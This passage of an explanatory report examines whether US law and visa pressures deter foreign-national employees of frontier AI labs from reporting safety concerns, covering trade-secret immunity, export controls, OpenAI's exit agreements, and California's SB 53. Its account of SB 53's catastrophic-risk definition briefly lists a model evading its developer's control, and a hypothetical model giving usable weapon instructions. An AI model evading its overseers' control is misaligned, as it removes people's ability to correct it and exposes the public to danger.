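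An honest reporter lacks that intent. For ordinary trade-secret theft, prosecutors must prove that she meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. For economic espionage, they must prove that she intended or knew that her actions would help a foreign government. Prosecutors failed to prove this in Ding's case. A confidential complaint to a US agency meets neither test. Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to get approval from the department's National Security Division before bringing an economic espionage charge under section 1831.

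The realistic danger for her is therefore the investigation itself. Agents could seize her devices and ask about her parents, and the lab could dismiss her long before anyone decided whether to charge her. Anming Hu, the Tennessee professor, eventually got his job back, but someone with 60 days to find a new sponsor can't wait that long.

Section 1831 could cover well-meaning people because it applies to any foreign government, including friendly ones, and the benefit to that government doesn't have to be economic. For example, an engineer who gave confidential model designs to a British regulator might know that they would be useful to Britain. A prosecution on those facts seems very unlikely, but the wording doesn't clearly rule it out.

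### What trade-secret law allows

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives some protection to people who report concerns. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person is not criminally or civilly liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets included in a court filing made under seal, and it applies regardless of citizenship.

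It fits the engineer's case fairly well. Knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government is a crime, so if she suspects that the lab did this, she can tell a federal official in confidence what the test showed, even if her suspicion turns out to be wrong. Her position is weaker if she thinks the lab made an honest misjudgement, because a dangerous decision is not necessarily unlawful.

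The immunity doesn't cover disclosure to journalists, foreign officials or independent evaluators such as METR. It also protects disclosing evidence more clearly than collecting it, and Congress added that it does not excuse unlawful access to material. She should be safe disclosing results she opened for her work, but much less so disclosing an executive's messages that she went looking for.

Someone who reports a concern may have a good defence under the immunity and still have to go through a lawsuit to establish it. In *Unum Group v. Loftus*, a 2016 case in a Massachusetts federal court, the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee whom security cameras had filmed carrying boxes of documents out of its offices. Loftus said he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. The judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit because the record did not yet show what the documents contained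 or how Loftus meant to use them. The judge also ordered him to give them up.

The immunity is also limited to trade-secret law. A lab could still sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, though courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against people who report crimes. The immunity doesn't protect her from being fired, and any remedy for retaliation has to come from other laws. The lab must mention the immunity in its confidentiality agreements or in a policy those agreements refer to. If it doesn't, it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from her in a federal trade-secret claim.

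A researcher could avoid much of the risk of copying documents by describing them instead. Through a lawyer, she can tell an official what the documents are called, where the lab keeps them and what they show, and the official can demand them from the lab. It would be a serious crime for the lab to destroy them to obstruct a federal investigation. But without copies, her complaint would be less persuasive at first, and the official might never follow it up.

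### Export-controlled and classified information

Test results that include the model's answers can raise a separate problem, because the answers may contain controlled technology. Passing them on can then be an export that needs a licence, even if the researcher has a good motive. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

The engineer would most clearly be exporting the transcript if she emailed it to a foreign regulator, such as an official in London, though a licence or an exception might be available for exports to Britain. Giving it to an American reporter in San Francisco would not normally be an export, but giving it to the reporter's Canadian colleague could be. The Commerce Department's rules exclude published information and make some allowance for manuscripts sent to editors for publication. Raw transcripts given as background would fit that allowance poorly, and the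 State Department's rules for weapons data are stricter.

Most safety complaints can be made without this material. The engineer could report that the model gave usable instructions in 14 of 50 attempts, while the lab reported 4. Those figures may be trade secrets, but they are very unlikely to be controlled technology because they don't show how to build anything.

Her own access could also become an issue, because the lab may have needed a licence to show her the transcript. Her report could reveal that she had unlicensed access, which would give the lab a reason to insist that she should never have opened the file.

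A company's secrets are not classified merely because they are alarming, but a lab may run tests with an agency that classifies the results. The government also holds that information about nuclear weapons design is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person produces it, so a model's answer could in principle be classified.

The engineer should have no lawful access to classified results, because non-citizens can't ordinarily get a security clearance. If she came across some by accident, she could tell the responsible agency's security office or inspector general that they exist, without repeating what they say. A colleague with a clearance could take a complaint to an inspector general or, through set procedures, to the congressional intelligence committees. Giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it can bring up to ten years in prison under the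 Espionage Act, and courts have not accepted a public-interest defence.

The table assumes that she is reporting a suspected crime in confidence.

| Who receives the material | Trade-secret immunity | Export-controlled technology | Classified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal or state official | Yes | No export if the official is a US citizen in the United States | Only if cleared and authorised for that material |
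| Her lawyer | Yes | No export if the lawyer is a US citizen or permanent resident in the United States | Only if cleared and authorised for that material |
| Outside evaluator, such as METR | No | Depends on the nationality and location of the staff who see it | Only if cleared and authorised for that material |
| British regulator | No | An export, which may need a licence | Only if the US government has approved the release |
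| Journalist | No | An export if the journalist is abroad or a foreign person | No |

### Can the same records protect her?

Labs mostly defend monitoring as protection for their technology, but a lab could also argue that it protects staff. If someone leaks a model design and colleagues suspect a Chinese engineer, good logs can clear her by showing that she never opened the file or had not seen the leaked version. Without logs, an investigator may have little evidence except gossip and her nationality.

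This argument is good, but it depends on investigators checking one record against another and on the accused employee seeing the evidence. A badge log alone would have placed Ding in Google's office on days when he was in China. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI's records couldn't help him because he never learned which messages were supposed to be the problem. A lab that wants its logs to protect people would have to put the accusation in writing, preserve the relevant records and let the employee or her lawyer respond to them before it decides.

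The people who receive safety reports should also work separately from the people who investigate leaks, because security staff can be asked to identify whoever made a report. In 2016, the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a senior hire. They sought help from a US law enforcement agency but never identified the writer. British regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million. At a lab, the reporting office could keep its files where the security team can't search them, and an outside lawyer could decide whether a leak investigation may examine messages that look like a complaint.

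Complete separation would go too far, because a spy could file a safety complaint as cover. Security staff still need to be able to stop anyone from copying weights, and having filed a complaint would not excuse it. The outside lawyer could confirm that the engineer had reported a concern about a named test and had good reason to save two files, without passing on the complaint itself.

Clear rules for talking to outsiders would prevent some disputes. Anthropic is giving METR staff access similar to an employee's, and has told its own staff that they should share information with METR, except in categories such as model architectures. Those categories include some of what a safety researcher might most want to discuss, but an employee would at least know beforehand which subjects could get her fired. Korbak has called for clear rules of this kind at every company.

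## Do these pressures keep foreign-national staff from reporting safety concerns?

Much of what might stop the engineer from reporting her doubts about the test would also stop an American in the same job. Both could lose their salary, shares and reputation in a small industry, and both have signed confidentiality agreements. The engineer faces added pressure because of her visa and her family in China. There is little direct evidence of how often these pressures keep people quiet.

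### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years on its governance and safety teams. The company asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused, although he stood to lose shares he had already earned. The shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued them at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a nonprofit that advises whistleblowers at AI companies.

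The clause had no end date, and people who signed it could not mention that it existed. OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017, but they became public only in May 2024, when Vox published an investigation after Kokotajlo refused to sign. By one estimate, more than 500 people may have signed. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the agreement would have stopped former employees from criticising OpenAI even on the basis of public facts.

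Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known that the agreements let the company take back earned shares. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on those provisions. OpenAI told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares and never would. It also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had made the same promise to them. Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements. These changes were voluntary, and Bullock and Arnold point out that the law would still let another lab propose the same clause.

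On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected, in a passage quoted by The Hill, that their contracts let them raise concerns only with the companies, which might be ignoring the problem. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement clauses, create anonymous ways to report concerns, support open criticism and not punish staff who share confidential information about risks.

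Six of the thirteen stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was then employed at either company. He still works there and leads a research team.

In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. They alleged that the company's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities, and made them give up any whistleblower award (Luskin, 2025, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*). OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. The SEC has not said publicly whether it acted on the complaint.

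That October, OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. AIWI warns that the promise not to retaliate may be voluntary, in which case an employee could not enforce it.

### Shares, secrecy and blacklisting

Even an employee who keeps her shares may have trouble selling them, because staff at a private company often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, called a tender offer. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this gives labs unusual leverage, for example to make employees sign broad secrecy agreements. (Koch founded AIWI, so the two sources are not independent.) Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to list on the stock market. This would weaken the leverage, because staff could eventually sell without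 the company's help, but a dismissed employee would still lose any shares she had not yet earned.

In March 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others*, a report on what discourages private-sector employees from reporting wrongdoing. It draws on interviews with officials at four federal agencies and with six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers. According to Sayidali and colleagues' summary, GAO found that sweeping secrecy agreements deter employees from reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable.

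Most of the specialists GAO interviewed also said that fear of retaliation discourages reports. One thought that being blacklisted from jobs across a whole field could matter more than punishment by the current employer. GAO chose its interviewees for their experience and did not estimate how many reports are never made. Its findings explain how secrecy agreements can silence people, but they can't show how often this happens at AI labs.

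Employees also watch what happens to colleagues. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Employees who can't tell whether a colleague was dismissed for raising concerns may keep quiet to be safe.

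### What a visa adds

Suppose an American colleague saw the same test as the engineer, owns as many shares and signed the same contract. The table compares what each risks by reporting the test.

| Possible cost | American colleague | Engineer on an H-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and unearned shares | Loses them if dismissed | Loses them if dismissed |
| Lawsuit over confidentiality | Can fight it at home | May have to fight it from abroad |
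| Time to find another job | As long as savings last | At most 60 days to find a new sponsor |
| Right to stay in the country | Unaffected | Ends unless a new sponsor files in time or she gets another status |
| Green card | Doesn't need one | Generally keeps her place in the queue, but a new employer must repeat the labour test and the petition |
| Family visits abroad | Little added risk | May need a new visa to return, and could face a Chinese exit ban |
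| Suspicion of spying | Less likely, unless colleagues see the person as Chinese | More likely, because of her citizenship and her parents |

The first row may show the largest financial cost, which is the same for both. The biggest difference is the right to stay. If the lab dismisses the American, he can live on his savings, consult a lawyer and wait for a good job. The engineer has to do all this while looking for an employer willing to sponsor her.

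Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of them sees a 10 percent chance of dismissal for reporting, and that the engineer has an 80 percent chance of finding a sponsor within 60 days. Her chance of having to leave the country because she reported is then 2 percent, while his is zero. If the Department of Homeland Security abolishes the grace period, her chance rises to nearly 10 percent, unless she has arranged another job before reporting.

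A 2 percent risk could easily deter someone from speaking up if she merely suspects that a report is misleading, especially if she has a mortgage or a child at school, though it may not deter someone who thinks the model could help build a weapon. The risk to her green card would be greater if USCIS had not yet approved the lab's petition. EPI, a Washington think tank that campaigns for workers' rights, estimates that 1.2 million people are waiting for employment-based green cards, most of them probably on H-1B visas.

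Fear can also exceed the real risk. Immigration lawyers in Baron's *H-1B visa* describe holding online meetings in 2025 for Silicon Valley employees who worried that they could not return from a trip abroad. Some of these employees had given up personal travel. The lawyers said that most visa holders were travelling without trouble and that the administration had not so far tried to stop people with work visas from returning. Employees who overestimate the risk of travelling may also overestimate the risk of reporting a safety concern.

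Suspicion of disloyalty is harder to measure. Many Chinese academics in the surveys described earlier felt that the US government racially profiled them. An engineer who feels the same way may expect officials to ask about her parents before asking about the test. She may also expect people at her own lab to wonder why a Chinese citizen was collecting documents about a weapons evaluation.

### Evidence from other workplaces

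No published study seems to compare how often H-1B workers and US citizens report wrongdoing. The closest evidence comes from accounting. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Does U.S. Immigration Policy Facilitate Financial Misconduct?*, tested whether companies misreported less after the annual H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, which reduced the number of accountants they could hire on the visa.

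The probability of an accounting irregularity fell by 2.3 percentage points at companies that had relied on H-1B visas for accounting jobs before the cut. The fall was larger where H-1B staff had more influence over financial reporting or fewer other job opportunities. The results of H-1B lotteries were consistent with this. Dai and colleagues argue that these employees have more to lose if fired for refusing a boss's demand or blowing the whistle, so managers can misreport more easily.

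Ron Hira, a political scientist at Howard University and a critic of the H-1B programme, objected that the data did not show how many H-1B accountants a company employed, because it came from a form that employers file before they petition for a worker. A company that applied for one accountant counted the same as a company that applied for 200.

Nemit Shroff, one of the researchers, conceded that the data were limited but said this added noise, not bias. He also argued that the number of H-1B accountants matters less than Hira thinks, because a manager may need only one person's help to fake revenue, according to TechTarget's *Employer power over H-1B workers could create financial risk*. Shroff's point about noise is reasonable, since random counting errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is. The lottery results also make it less likely that some other change in 2004 explains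 the whole finding.

But the study measures irregularities, and an accountant could contribute to one either by taking part under pressure or by noticing it and staying silent. Both could happen at an AI lab. A manager might press an engineer on a visa to soften a test report, and if she later reported the problem, she would also be reporting her own work.

In *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, Grittner and Johnson (2020) measured complaints more directly, though among very different workers. They studied Secure Communities, a programme the US government introduced county by county between 2008 and 2013. It required local agencies to give immigration authorities the fingerprints of people arrested for other matters, which raised the risk of deportation. They compared how often workers' complaints led to federal workplace-safety inspections before and after each county joined,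 in industries with larger and smaller shares of Hispanic workers.

Grittner and Johnson estimated that the programme cut complaints by at least 18 percent in workplaces where all workers were Hispanic, relative to workplaces with no Hispanic workers. Injuries rose by at least 16 percent on the same comparison, so the fall in complaints did not mean that workplaces had become safer. The effect disappeared in unionised workplaces, which they attribute to unions protecting people who file anonymously.

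Their main analysis covered farms, building sites and factories, where many workers were undocumented or had relatives who were. An engineer with a valid visa has much less reason to fear that contact with a federal agency will lead to deportation. She fears instead that her employer will find out and dismiss her. The union result is relevant here because it suggests that people are more willing to raise a complaint when someone else can file it for them.

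If visa dependence makes employees afraid to complain, it might also make them afraid to ask for more money. Joseph Stice, an accounting professor at George Mason University, suggested in HR Dive that employers may be using "the visa itself as partial compensation". But *Are College Graduate Immigrants on Work Visas Cheaper than Natives?* finds that highly educated workers on temporary visas earned about 29.5 percent more than comparable US-born workers between 2010 and 2017, although the gap shrank from 63.5 to 17.4 percent over the period. In any case, pay is a poor substitute for data on complaints, because a lab may pay an engineer well for her rare skills and she may still be afraid to accuse it of misleading the government.

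### Anthropic's warning to investors

In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors about "targeted immigration or visa actions" in a filing that also lists the risks of investigations, enforcement and licensing restrictions, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). It is unusual for a frontier lab to acknowledge in writing that a dispute over AI policy could affect its employees' visas.

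Anthropic had reasons to expect trouble. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to drop restrictions on some military uses. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. But Hindustan Times notes that the filing does not show that any visa action has followed.

Government action against an employer can affect its foreign staff. Rahman reports that the administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from the labour-certification programme, which handles the labour test for green cards. A suspension can therefore delay green cards for employees who have done nothing wrong.

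Whether these pressures discourage a safety report depends largely on whom the report would embarrass. An Anthropic employee on a visa might hesitate to criticise the administration's AI policy in public, because she could draw attention to herself and her colleagues. If she told a federal agency in confidence that Anthropic had misreported a test, she would be helping the government, which would have little reason to punish her. The filing is therefore better evidence that employees may be deterred from public debate than that they are hiding concerns about a lab.

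### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the charge of prejudice

A lab employee can also get into trouble for warning about foreign spies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the OpenAI researcher who wrote the 2023 memo "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", said in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had warned that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. After he shared the memo with board members, he said, human resources gave him a formal warning and told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

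He said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him in April 2024 was that he had shared a document on safety and security with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had checked it for sensitive material and that sharing such drafts was normal at the time. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was why it was dismissing him rather than giving him another warning.

OpenAI has said that it appreciated the concerns he raised, that they did not lead to his departure, and that it disagrees with many of his later claims about its work. He and OpenAI agree that he shared a document with outsiders, but they disagree about whether it was confidential and whether the memo played any part in his departure. The remark about racism is known only from his account, and outsiders cannot check it.

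If someone in human resources did say it, they could have had a sensible reason. OpenAI employs Chinese researchers, and a memo with that title could make colleagues suspicious of them. A manager might reasonably have asked Aschenbrenner to write about weak access controls without mentioning nationality. But calling the concern itself racist would have been a mistake, because China does try to steal technology and the company needed to know whether it could stop the theft.

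People probably wouldn't call a Chinese engineer racist for raising the same weakness, but if she said that Chinese intelligence could easily copy the weights, a colleague might ask how she knew.

### Foreign nationals who spoke out

Some foreign nationals have criticised labs publicly. Jan Leike, a German researcher who jointly led an OpenAI team on controlling advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month. Aschenbrenner, also German, gave his long interview within weeks of his dismissal. We can't tell from their nationality whether either needed a visa at the time, and Germans have much less to fear from their home government than Chinese citizens do. Nanda is British and works in London, so his signature on the 2024 letter is not evidence about visa dependence.

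Lab employees have become much more outspoken since then. More than 1,000 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow AI development, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that one colleague wrote in a staff group chat that this was "what we've all been saying", and that some employees began urging senior executives to pause development.

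Many of these people were probably foreign nationals, given who works at the labs, but neither report breaks them down by nationality or visa. The July letter was also fairly safe to sign, since OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's cofounders signed it too. An engineer who told the government that her lab had misreported a particular test would be taking a much bigger risk, possibly alone.

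Anonymous signatures could provide a better test. About half of the more than 450 Google and OpenAI employees who signed a letter backing Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon withheld their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. If visa holders withheld their names much more often than citizens in similar jobs, that would be good evidence that immigration status affects who speaks openly. The organisers of such a letter could ask signatories about their status in confidence and publish only the totals, but none seems to have done so.

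### Rehiring, and other reasons for silence

The strongest reason to doubt that visas silence many researchers at the leading labs is that their skills are scarce. These companies compete for experienced people, and a rival's lawyers can prepare a visa petition quickly. Speaking out has not always ended careers either. AIWI reports that William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who both signed the 2024 letter after leaving OpenAI, now work at Anthropic.

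An AI doctorate doesn't guarantee an easy job search, though. Huy Tu, a research scientist from Vietnam working in AI at Instagram, was one of about 11,000 people Meta laid off in November 2022. Tu had 90 days to find another job, probably because Meta gave staff notice before the 60-day period began. According to KSFR's *This AI expert has 90 days to find a job* (2023), Tu found the competition "crazy", and the head of one AI start-up said visa costs and paperwork put such applicants at a disadvantage. Tu was searching during a wave of layoffs, and demand for AI researchers has grown enormously since. But Tu hadn't been accused of anything, whereas an engineer dismissed for mishandling confidential information would have to explain that to every prospective employer.

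Employees also stay quiet for reasons unrelated to immigration. The engineer might ask about the test and get a convincing answer, or she might think a report would achieve nothing. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Some people dislike public fights. Semafor's *Silicon Valley divided over response to Minneapolis shootings* (2026) relays a report that many people in AI would rather stay quiet than get drawn into politics.

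Visa holders may also be younger and more junior than their American colleagues. Junior staff see fewer decisions and have less influence, so visa holders might report less even if they had green cards. A fair comparison would have to match people by seniority, team and what they had seen.

### Has a lab threatened anyone's visa?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a frontier lab threatening an employee's visa to stop a safety report. As far as published accounts show, no one who spoke out at OpenAI or Anthropic has said that a manager brought up their immigration status.

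The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance. Hundreds of people may have signed OpenAI's exit terms, but the terms stayed hidden for about seven years because those who signed could not talk about them. An employee who gave in to a threat over her visa would have even less reason to publicise it while she needed the lab's sponsorship.

A manager would also rarely need to make such a threat, because an engineer on an H-1B already knows that dismissal could force her to leave the country and may stay silent without being reminded. The accounting study makes it plausible that this happens at AI labs, but nobody has measured whether it does. Asking former employees whether they had withheld a concern, and why, would reveal more than searching for explicit threats.

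## What does United States law protect today?

If the lab dismissed the engineer for reporting the test, she could challenge the dismissal only under a law that forbids it. Most American employees work "at will", which means an employer may dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't prohibit. Whistleblower laws are exceptions to that rule, and Congress has written them one industry at a time.

### The federal patchwork

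Congress has usually passed whistleblower protections after a scandal. Sayidali and colleagues trace the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to Enron's collapse and the Dodd-Frank Act to the 2008 financial crisis. Both deal mainly with securities and finance. Another statute protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even when nobody has broken a law, but it covers only federal employees. No AI disaster has yet pushed Congress to pass an equivalent for private labs. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) would provide one, but it is still a bill.

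Bullock and Arnold imagine a lab whose new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The lab adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and it misrepresents its test results in public. In 2025, they thought it highly uncertain whether the lab would have broken any law, and they doubted that an employee fired for reporting this to a government agency would have any legal recourse.

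A few federal provisions might still help the engineer. 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) makes it a crime to harm someone's livelihood in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. Lying to the government about the test could be such an offence. But only prosecutors can enforce that section, and a prosecution wouldn't restore her job.

A foreign researcher may have a better claim if her lab works for the Pentagon. Under 10 U.S.C. 4701, a defence contractor may not punish an employee for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She could report to a member of Congress, an inspector general or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, among others. A parallel law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, covers contractors of most other agencies. Both laws apply regardless of citizenship. She would complain first to the agency's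 inspector general and could later sue.

No reported case seems to apply either contractor law to a frontier lab. A court might require a closer link between the danger and the government's contract than the researcher could show. The Pentagon has also made some AI deals as "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement that many procurement laws don't cover.

Once labs list on the stock market, Sarbanes-Oxley would protect an employee who reported that her company had misled shareholders about a safety test, but not one who reported only that the model was dangerous.

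### California's general whistleblower law

California Labor Code section 1102.5 prohibits employers in every industry from retaliating against employees who disclose what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. It protects disclosures to a government agency, a manager above the employee or a colleague with authority to investigate.

The engineer's suspicion that her lab lied to the federal government fits this well. She needs reasonable grounds for it but doesn't have to be right. The section also protects an employee who refuses to take part in breaking the law, for example one who refuses a manager's request to falsify the test report.

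A researcher can be protected before she reports anything. CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections* explains that an employer may not retaliate because it believes that someone may disclose a violation. A lab would therefore break the law if it found test results saved on her laptop and dismissed her to prevent a complaint, though it would probably claim that it had dismissed her for copying files.

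The California Supreme Court read section 1102.5 broadly in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023). A nightclub worker complained to the owner about unpaid wages, and he fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The court held that her complaint was a disclosure even though the owner already knew he hadn't paid her. By the same reasoning, the engineer would be protected when complaining to the managers who approved the misleading report.

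In court, she would have to show that her disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal. The lab would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, which is a high standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps employees whose managers don't reveal their motives. But a lab that had documented a breach of its security rules by the employee might well meet the standard.

Section 1102.5 doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. A researcher who thinks the lab's scientists ran a test honestly but misjudged the result needs another source of protection.

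### What SB 53 adds

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It expands the set of violations that employees of frontier labs can report, and it protects some of those employees when they report a danger that doesn't break any law.

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to meet the computing threshold, and only OpenAI as also meeting the revenue threshold. More companies are almost certainly covered now.

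California law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaching any of these duties violates state law, so section 1102.5 protects employees in any job who report a breach.

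That may be the most useful part of SB 53 for the engineer. The federal crime of making a false statement requires a knowing lie, which she may be unable to prove. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Even a sincere report on the weapons test could therefore be a violation if it was careless.

### Which employees may report a catastrophic danger

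California Labor Code section 1107.1, reproduced by FindLaw, protects covered employees who report a danger even if the lab has broken no law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the lab's work has put the public in "specific and substantial danger".

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines covered employees as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A critical safety incident can be the theft of model weights that causes injury or property loss, so the Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security. A narrow reading might cover only safety-team members who deal with catastrophic risk. No court seems to have chosen between the two readings.

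The engineer would probably qualify if she designed or ran the weapons test. If she only maintained the software it ran on, the lab could argue that she doesn't qualify, and she might not get an answer until she sued. Export rules could make this worse for foreign nationals, because a lab that keeps Chinese citizens out of weapons evaluations also weakens their claim to be responsible for handling those risks.

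Neither California law covers contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. Someone on an H-1B visa who works at a lab but is employed by a staffing firm would have the same problem. She could try to persuade a court that she was really the lab's employee.

San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that earlier drafts covered any employee, contractor or board member, until amendments in early September 2025 narrowed them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said labs feared that insiders would misuse broader protection and reveal trade secrets. Companies do have secrets worth protecting, but this is a weak reason to leave people out, because Section 1107.1 protects only reports to officials and to certain people inside the company. An employee who passed secrets to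 a rival would be unprotected under both the broad and the narrow definitions of who is covered.

### The catastrophic-risk threshold

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

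- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The engineer's worry about weapons is the kind SB 53 covers, but she would have to connect it to a number of casualties. A result such as 14 usable answers in 50 attempts doesn't show how many people an attacker could kill. The lab could also answer that similar instructions are already online, because SB 53 excludes risks from information publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form.

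The definition excludes some serious dangers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate events without meeting the single-incident test. A huge cyberattack that a human directs wouldn't count either.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger, including a foreseeable risk that hasn't yet hurt anyone. San Francisco Public Press argues that the law mostly protects reports of harm that has already happened, but the text doesn't support this. Most types of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but the law uses that term to decide which employees are covered rather than what they may report.

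An employee needs only reasonable cause, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy overstated the difficulty when she told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. Still, an engineer on a visa may not want to risk her career on a judge's view of a casualty estimate, especially when experts at her own lab disagree about it.

### Where the report can go

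The statute protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her or another covered employee with authority to investigate. It does not protect her if she tells a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR, even if the danger is imminent. The statute does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI thinks the term may not include members of Congress.

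The attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline and must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, but confidentiality is less certain after that. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to intervene if the lab has broken no law, so a researcher could make a fully protected report that the office has no power to act on.

Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any who are accused in the report.

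A person needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee who sincerely misread the evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the lab identified and dismissed her. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the lab from trying to identify her, which might be easy if only a dozen people had opened the draft she complained about.

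### Injunctions, damages and penalties

A temporary injunction may be the most valuable remedy for someone on a visa. A court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the lab violated section 1107.1, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. The injunction stays in force during an appeal. California offers similar injunctions to people who sue under section 1102.5.

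A court order that put the engineer back on the payroll within the 60-day grace period could save her H-1B status, though the lab might have to file a new petition if USCIS had revoked the old one. She would have to find a lawyer and win the order within weeks, while looking for a new sponsor. Judges are often reluctant to reinstate an employee before trial, and the order wouldn't stop the lab from disciplining her for unrelated conduct.

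If she waits for a final judgment, she can seek damages and legal fees. San Francisco Public Press notes that SB 53 doesn't mention companies taking back shares, which OpenAI once threatened to do in its exit agreements. She could still claim lost shares as part of her damages, but a court would have to decide what the private company's shares were worth.

Lawyers disagree about the penalty for retaliation under SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) warns employers that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the $1 million penalty applies to SB 53's other duties and that the penalty for retaliation is $10,000. The institute is probably right, because the larger penalty belongs to the transparency rules, which are in a different code. For a company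 with more than $500 million in revenue, $10,000 is trivial, so only the employee's own lawsuit could be a real deterrent.

SB 53 could also face a federal challenge. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. If a suit overturned SB 53's transparency rules, section 1102.5 would still apply, but lab employees would have fewer violations to report under it.

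### New York and Illinois

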